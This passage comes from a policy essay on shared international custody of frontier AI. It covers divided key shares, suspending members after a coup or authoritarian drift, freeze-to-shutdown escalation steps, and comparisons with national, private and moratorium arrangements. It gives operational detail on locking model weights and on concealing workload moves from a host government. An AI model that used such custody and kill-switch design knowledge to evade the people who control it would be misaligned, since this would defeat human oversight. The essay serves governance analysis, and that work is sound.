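In September 2022, 13 months after the takeover, the American government announced a Swiss foundation to hold the $3.5 billion. Its four trustees were the two economists, an American official and a Swiss official. Decisions must be unanimous, although trustees may abstain, so any trustee can block a payment.

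The foundation has been much better at keeping the money than at using it. Afghan Fund (2026) reports that it held assets of $4.11 billion at the end of 2025 and that its board approved a payment policy only in June 2026. That summer, Ahady said the fund hadn't paid out anything, according to DawatMedia24's *Afghanistan’s Swiss-Based Sovereign Fund Grows to $4.2 Billion Amid Legal Battles*. The Taliban's economy minister was still asking for the country's reserves on 25 November (Pajhwok Afghan News, *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan’s frozen reserves*, 2026).

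American officials say the money will return to Afghanistan's central bank once the bank is free of political interference and has adequate controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. SIGAR asked what political independence would mean for a bank whose top three officials are Taliban leaders, and suggested that Congress might demand more detailed criteria. Without more detail, even a successor regime willing to comply wouldn't know what it had to do.

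### Who should get a suspended key share

In both cases the country storing the asset decided who owned it. That wouldn't work well for an AI project whose main host is also the member under suspicion. If the American regime changed, the State Department would certify the new rulers. The treaty would need its own test for recognizing a government, and the other eight members would have to apply it.

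The simplest option is to let nobody inherit the share. The partners keep it out of use until the member returns, and the member keeps its financial claims. Giving the share to exiles would preserve a vote for the country's lawful government, but the exiles might split, lose their mandate or depend on whichever state shelters them. Trustees would be more stable, but whoever chooses them gains considerable power, as the Afghan case shows.

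Leaving a suspended member's share unused makes it easier for the remaining holders to block access to the model. If unlocking takes six shares, then after three suspensions all six remaining holders must agree, and after four nobody can unlock it. The partners could lower the threshold as members leave, but that would help a hostile group that suspended honest members one at a time. Appointing replacement holders is safer, if the treaty names them in advance.

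The treaty should also say how a suspended member can return. After executive aggrandizement, the suspension could lapse every six months unless six of the other eight members voted to renew it, so a reforming government like Magyar's wouldn't need a large majority to return. After a coup, it would be better to keep the suspension until the other members voted to lift it, because coup leaders can wait out a deadline and need only three sympathetic members to block a renewal.

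### From a freeze to a shutdown

The partners have four main responses, which become more disruptive in this order:

| Step | Suggested decision rule | Can the partners reverse it? | Could it provoke a seizure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze new permissions | Any three of the eight others, for 72 hours | Yes, within minutes | Somewhat, since it warns the suspect |
| 2. Refresh key shares without the member | Six of eight | Yes, by issuing the member a new share | Little if quiet, more if announced |
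| 3. Move workloads to other countries | Six of eight | Yes, over days or weeks | Yes, because local staff will notice |
| 4. Shut down the member's compute | Six of eight, plus a second trigger unless there is an open coup | Yes if licences lapse; no if chips destroy themselves | Very likely, if new rulers can still reach readable weights |

Freezing comes first because new rulers may move faster than any tribunal. On 4 February 2021, three days after Myanmar's coup, someone tried to move about $1 billion out of the central bank's account in New York. Reuters' *U.S. blocked Myanmar junta attempt to empty $1 billion New York Fed* (2021) reports that the Federal Reserve's safeguards blocked the transaction. Officials then stalled until an executive order gave them the authority to block the transfer indefinitely. The request was in the central bank's name, and Reuters notes that the junta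 had already installed a new governor there. Checking credentials wouldn't have been enough, because the new rulers controlled the people who had them.

A custody treaty should give partners explicit authority to freeze approvals for a member, so that they don't have to stall on its requests. During a freeze, they would approve no new decryptions, retraining jobs or machines in the member's territory, but services already running there would continue on daily licences. If any three of the other eight members can order a freeze, three hostile members can do so without good reason. The treaty could require them to wait a year before ordering another, since otherwise they could renew the freeze indefinitely.

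At least six of the other members must take part in refreshing the shares without the member, or they won't be able to unlock the model themselves. They should refresh the shares before moving any workloads. Otherwise, a suspicious ruler who sees the services leaving could combine his share with those of sympathetic members.

Moving a member's workloads to other sites is easy or nearly impossible, depending on how many of the chips it hosts. In a project with a million chips, the other sites could take over the work of a country hosting 62,500 if they had about 7% spare capacity. If the United States dropped out with half the chips, the other sites would have to do twice their normal work. The partners would have to decide beforehand which hospitals, ministries and companies would lose service.

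The host can also tell from a sudden move what is coming. American officials worried about this in 1975, when they considered inventing a "mistake" to explain why they were flying nuclear bombs out of Turkey. AI partners could avoid needing a pretext by refreshing shares every month and moving workloads between countries several times a year, so that the first signs of a real withdrawal would look like an ordinary exercise.

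When a regime changes gradually, shutting down the compute comes last because it removes the new rulers' main reason to leave the machines alone. If they expect to lose the model anyway, they may as well try to extract it while it is running. A president could also present the shutdown as a foreign attack on his country's hospitals and order the engineers to help him. Before the shutdown, partners can weaken that claim by moving essential services abroad and leave him less to extract by letting the keys expire.

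An open coup doesn't allow time for such care. The partners should immediately refuse to renew the captured site's daily licences, and use the hours before they expire to refresh the shares and move whatever they can. Hospitals that depend on the site may lose service, but renewing would give the plotters another day of access to readable weights.

If a treaty lets the partners destroy chips, it should allow this only at a site that hostile forces already hold, and only after the partners have tried and failed to erase the keys.

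## Shared custody compared with the alternatives

Divided keys, daily licences and suspension votes are expensive, slow and politically awkward, so they make sense only if they restrain new rulers better than something simpler would. Alternatively, one democratic government could run frontier AI by itself, private companies could build it under ordinary law, many competing holders could each have a system, or governments could agree that nobody builds the most dangerous systems. Shared custody would most likely be an international project whose members divide the keys, as in Forethought's nine-country plan.

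### The case for each arrangement

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. A single government project could pool the country's chips and build a longer lead over China, then use that lead to slow down when the work became dangerous. American companies would no longer race each other, and the government could protect one project with its best security. Davidson and Hadshar, in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, set out much of this case but end up doubting it. A national project also wouldn't need Dutch or Japanese approval in an emergency, and voters could remove the president who oversees it, unlike a company's chief executive.

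The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, questions how much control voters would have. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Bostrom would leave development to one or more companies that sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals of the host. The host would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or make foreigners sell their shares. Some data centres would be abroad to make expropriation harder.

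Bostrom mainly argues that property law is old and well tested, unlike any new institution for AGI. Powerful people in many countries would have a personal reason to resist a government seizing the company, because they would lose money. He also argues that his model is fairer than a national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal ownership and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts an American national project at 0.96 and global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

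That comparison is more about profits than control. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, though he'd like both profits and votes to be spread widely. If a company issued 900 million shares with one vote each and a million founder shares with 1,000 votes each, the founder shares would carry 0.1% of the profits and 53% of the votes. A ruler who could intimidate a few founders could then control the company without expropriating anyone.

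Davidson and Hadshar prefer several competing projects. Each has the expertise to notice if a rival has built a secret loyalty into its models, and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems widely, so a leader's opponents can buy them too. A monopoly could promise the same access but later withdraw it, whereas competing companies have to sell to survive. The obvious drawback is a race in which companies neglect safety. Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could limit the race, and that companies might also compete to look safe.

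William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's nine-country plan, tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option. Forethought argues that it would constrain the leading country more than a national project would, and reduce racing more than leaving development to regulated companies would. It would also be easier to set up than a UN project and would concede less to authoritarian states. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), if AI progress accelerated enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It would then matter a great deal whether one country or several controlled it.

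Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject all of these plans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, so it hardly matters who owns it. Even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable to them. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would do four things:

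- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations
- require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²²
- keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, in monitored facilities
- restrict research that would make AI more capable or make violations harder to detect

The halt might last for decades. It would also prevent a regime from inheriting a superintelligent system, because there wouldn't be one.

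These options can be combined. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several treaty proposals that allow only a joint laboratory to train models above one compute threshold and ban all training above a higher one. In Tolga Bilge's proposal, the thresholds are 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Bostrom's companies could also use some of the locks that shared custody needs. He briefly imagines several parties jointly holding the power to disable critical AI hardware remotely.

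### Four ways a regime could change or a rival catch up

The table gives a grade for each arrangement in four cases, with the United States as the leading state. The grades are judgements based on the assumption that each arrangement exists and works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Arrangement | Gradual aggrandizement in the leading state | Coup in a minor partner | Several partners turn authoritarian together | An outsider catches up |
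|---|---|---|---|---|
| One democratic government | Bad: new rulers get the whole system | Good: the partner has nothing to seize | Good: the weights stay safe, though allies are lost | Good: a long lead and quick decisions |
| Private developers under law | Poor: courts and investors cause delay | Fair: plotters get local data centres and shares | Fair: partners can vote together, but the host can overrule them | Fair: fast development, little room to slow down |
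| Many competing holders | Fair: good only if some holders are abroad | Poor if the partner holds a complete system | Poor: several complete systems change hands | Fair: no monopoly to lose, but everyone races |
| International project with divided keys | Fair: the locks must hold and partners must act | Good: plotters get one key share and a few chips | Poor: four partners can block, six can seize | Fair: a longer lead, but slower decisions |
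| Nobody builds the most dangerous systems | Fair: older models and chips remain | Good: few chips, all under inspection | Poor: fewer governments enforce the limits | Bad unless members can stop the outsider |

A national project does well in every column except the first, so the case for it depends on how likely aggrandizement is at home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the leading state's government dismantles its own checks, and a 60% chance that an international project's locks would then keep the model from it. The international project would have a 6% chance of preventing a seizure. It would be the better choice if its slower decisions raised the chance of an equally bad defeat by an outsider by less than six percentage points. If the chance of aggrandizement were only 2%, that limit would fall to 1.2 points. People who disagree about shared custody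 may simply disagree about how likely aggrandizement is and how much slower decisions would raise the chance of defeat.

Private ownership gets a low grade in the first column because a leader can use legal means to take a company. Russia's government dismantled the oil company Yukos with huge tax claims after arresting its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003, and its main production unit ended up with the state oil company Rosneft. Yukos had foreign shareholders, and in 2014 arbitrators awarded about $50 billion to its former majority owners, who spent years trying to collect it. As with the Suez Canal, the owners were left with a claim to money after the state took the asset.

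Bostrom acknowledges that AI companies may be easier targets than defence contractors, which protect themselves partly by putting factories in important political districts. An AI company would employ fewer people relative to its value, and voters might blame it for taking their jobs. He hopes a wide circle of investors would defend it instead. But a leader can seize a company and compensate only the loyal shareholders, leaving the rest to sue.

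Having many holders doesn't help much against aggrandizement if they are all in the same country. Five American companies may watch each other closely, but the same president can give orders to all five. A holder under another government would still have a comparable system if the president took control of the American ones. The drawback appears in the next two columns. Coup plotters in a partner country with its own frontier system could seize a complete model, whereas under divided keys they would get one share and perhaps 6% of the chips.

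An agreement not to build superintelligence would not remove models that already exist. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is nearly six times the limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement. New rulers would still have such models and could run them on any chips they captured. Scher and colleagues want to keep beneficial uses of current AI, but they concede that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be much more intrusive. Governments would then need some form of custody even under this agreement.

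The agreement also depends on everyone either joining or being stopped from developing frontier AI outside it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. They propose cutting outsiders off from chips, then imposing sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting their AI development by other means.

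Forethought's draft for an international project requires permission only for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times Scher and colleagues' limit. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took half of the 10²⁷ threshold, so an outsider could train a model that large without permission. The project would try to stay ahead by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

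### Whether a coalition is safer than one democracy

MacAskill gives two reasons to think that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single member. Each country would fear losing power to the others, so its negotiators would demand checks and balances. And few leaders of democracies want authoritarian rule, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random.

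The second reason can be quantified. If each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting authoritarian rule, there is only a 0.09% chance that at least five do, which is what it takes for the median leader to want it. With the common shock from the key-sharing example, the chances rise to 12.5% for a single leader and 3.8% for the median of nine, so a coalition is still safer, but by a factor of about three instead of a hundred.

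Unequal votes are a bigger problem for this argument. In Forethought's plan, the United States holds 52% of the equity and so decides most questions. If the nine leaders are ranked by how authoritarian they are and weighted by their votes, the median is always the American president. On ordinary decisions, the coalition is therefore exactly as authoritarian as the United States. The median argument applies only to the few decisions that also need other founders' consent, and only if the United States can't act without that consent by taking over the data centres.

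A coalition is also more likely than a single country to contain an authoritarian government. With the same independent 10% risks, there is a 61% chance that at least one of nine members becomes authoritarian. MacAskill's argument is therefore about who controls the project, and it depends on locks that stop one bad member from doing much harm, because without them, adding members mostly adds points of failure.

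### The monopoly as a prize

MacAskill says most of the benefit of an international project comes from having a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a while, and from limiting the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. The monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments. But it would also mean that anyone who captured the project faced no rival with a comparable system.

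An attacker has to succeed only once to capture a monopoly. Suppose instead that five independent holders each have a 10% chance of falling into hostile hands. The chance that all five fall is 0.001%, but the chance that at least one does is 41%. Which risk matters more depends on what a single captured system can do. Five holders are more dangerous than one if a single model is enough to design a catastrophic biological weapon, because each holder is another chance for capture. But if the main danger is a ruler whom nobody can resist, the extra holders are very valuable because four could still oppose whoever captured the fifth.

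Forethought has published arguments on both sides. Its coup report advises against centralising development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, two of the report's three authors, also wrote the case for several projects. They think centralisation is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but they stress how unsure they are. MacAskill lists concentration of power among his main hesitations about an international project.

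"Unless other risks require it" is a vague test, but Davidson and Hadshar name several things that would change their minds. They would reconsider if a single project could protect its weights from theft and several projects couldn't, or if governments couldn't regulate the race between Western companies. They would also reconsider if centralising gave the United States a larger lead without making China speed up, or if someone designed a single project with reliable protection against coups. They give misaligned AI less than a 10% chance of causing disaster, which is lower than many researchers' estimates, so people who fear it more may accept a monopoly more readily.

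Shared custody is an attempt to stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it has enormous power, a problem Davidson and Hadshar raise. Written rules clearly wouldn't stop it. Key shares stored abroad are better, because the project's leaders can't override them by decree. But they don't bring back the project's competitors, so if this safeguard fails, the new rulers will have the most advanced system in the world and nobody outside will have one close to it.

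### How long custody of one model matters

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap averaged 8 points on its capability index, which combines many tests. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released its weights in April 2026, five months after Google released its closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5.

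The real gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, the outside companies that run open models for private testing may run them badly, which would make the models look worse than they are. On a test of furniture assembly in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months. A reasonable range is therefore four to eight months. If partners denied new rulers a model in January, the rulers could probably download an equally good one between May and September.

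A lock on one model would stay useful long enough to matter in a coup, which usually succeeds or fails within days, but not for the years that executive aggrandizement can take. The partners would have to keep each new model locked as well, because protection over that longer period would come from the whole series of locks. Most courts and treaty bodies would take so long to rule on a lock on one model that it would be nearly worthless by then.

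Fast-moving open models also weaken the case for custody. The strongest argument for divided keys is that a leader with exclusive access could overpower everyone else. If his opponents can download a model only four months behind his, his access isn't very exclusive, although he may still have far more chips than they do.

Three things could lengthen the lag or make it more important. Companies might keep their best systems unreleased, which would put the true frontier further ahead than published scores show. Developers of open models might also depend partly on *distillation*, which means training on a closed model's answers, and they can't do that with a model outsiders may not query. Most importantly, progress could speed up. The computing needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds each year, so four months of progress cuts it by about 30%. MacAskill considers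 a scenario in which efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, four months of progress would cut the computing needed by a factor of 46.

### Why control of compute may last longer

Chips are harder to spread than model weights because they are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. This makes compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", according to a description that Scholefield and colleagues quote.

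The rate of algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of how long a shortage of chips would hold new rulers back. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips 100 days to train, and the new rulers have only 1,000 chips. With today's methods, the same run would take them more than 27 years. But if the computing needed falls by two-thirds every year, they could wait four years and then train an equally capable model in about 120 days. A hundredfold shortage would therefore delay them by roughly four years and a tenfold shortage by about two, while a lock on one model would delay them by months.

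These estimates depend on steady progress and on the new rulers learning the better methods. Progress can also jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. They expect limits on chips alone to work for only a few years before ordinary consumer computers become dangerous, so they would restrict research too. A custody arrangement that controlled chips but left research free would face the same deadline.

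Controlling compute also works best against rulers who don't already have it. It could hold back a coup government in a minor partner or an outsider with few chips. But a new American regime would start with most of the world's AI computing on its own soil, so only limits enforced inside the chips already there, or a cut in the supply of new ones, would restrain it.

### Why a leading state might agree

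The hardest thing to explain about shared custody is why the United States would restrict its own future governments. One possible reason is insurance, since the party in power may lose the next election and may fear what its opponents would do with an unrestricted model. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg has similarly argued that parties create strong constitutional courts when they expect to lose power and want someone to restrain the winners.

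Whether a party should accept such insurance depends on how often it expects to govern. Suppose it values sole control of the model at 10 when it governs, and shared control at 8. When its rivals govern, it values their sole control at 0 and shared control at 5. If it expects to govern half the time, sharing is worth 6.5 on average and sole control by whoever governs is worth 5, so it should agree to share. It should refuse if it expects to govern more than about 71% of the time. A leader who intends never to lose another election will always refuse, so the limits have to be in place before such a leader takes office. In the United States, a treaty also needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so both parties must usually believe they could lose power.

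Forethought gives more immediate reasons for the United States to share the project. Partners would split costs that could reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by the end of the decade, and they could guarantee the project priority access to chips. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help if the result didn't leave the United States completely dominant, and some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work on a purely national project. The United States would also give up little control, because Forethought's plan has it run the project day to day and gives other countries real influence over only a small number of decisions.

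The partners' bargaining power comes partly from threats. They could withhold chip-making machines, sell them to China instead, close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. MacAskill also mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. He accepts that many of these threats seem unlikely now, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all their power. He adds that the threats wouldn't have to be very credible, because the demands on the United States wouldn't be particularly burdensome.

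That may be true of votes on deployment or on the values a model should follow. It is much less convincing for divided keys and kill switches, the measures that would restrain a hostile American government. Washington could grant the votes, which would constrain it less, and refuse the keys and kill switches. The partners would then have a seat on the board but little protection against a change of regime.

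The prospects of an international project depend partly on what American leaders believe about AI. If they think it will be about as important as electricity, MacAskill expects cost-sharing to matter more. If they expect it to improve itself explosively, they would give up more for an agreement, and other countries' threats would become more credible. He thinks an international project is more likely if leaders expect explosive self-improvement, but that they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity.

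The alternatives need less agreement than shared custody does. Private companies already develop frontier AI, and Bostrom notes that governments could start moving towards his model immediately, whereas a new international body might take years to negotiate. No international organisation is publicly known to run a frontier AI project. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement lacks political support, so they propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

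MacAskill suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, since eight separate negotiations would leave each of them weak. They could also buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only in a joint project, or start a programme of their own, an "Airbus for AGI". Starting their own programme is probably their most useful threat, because if Washington refused to share control, carrying it out would put them on the way to a frontier system that a new American regime didn't hold.
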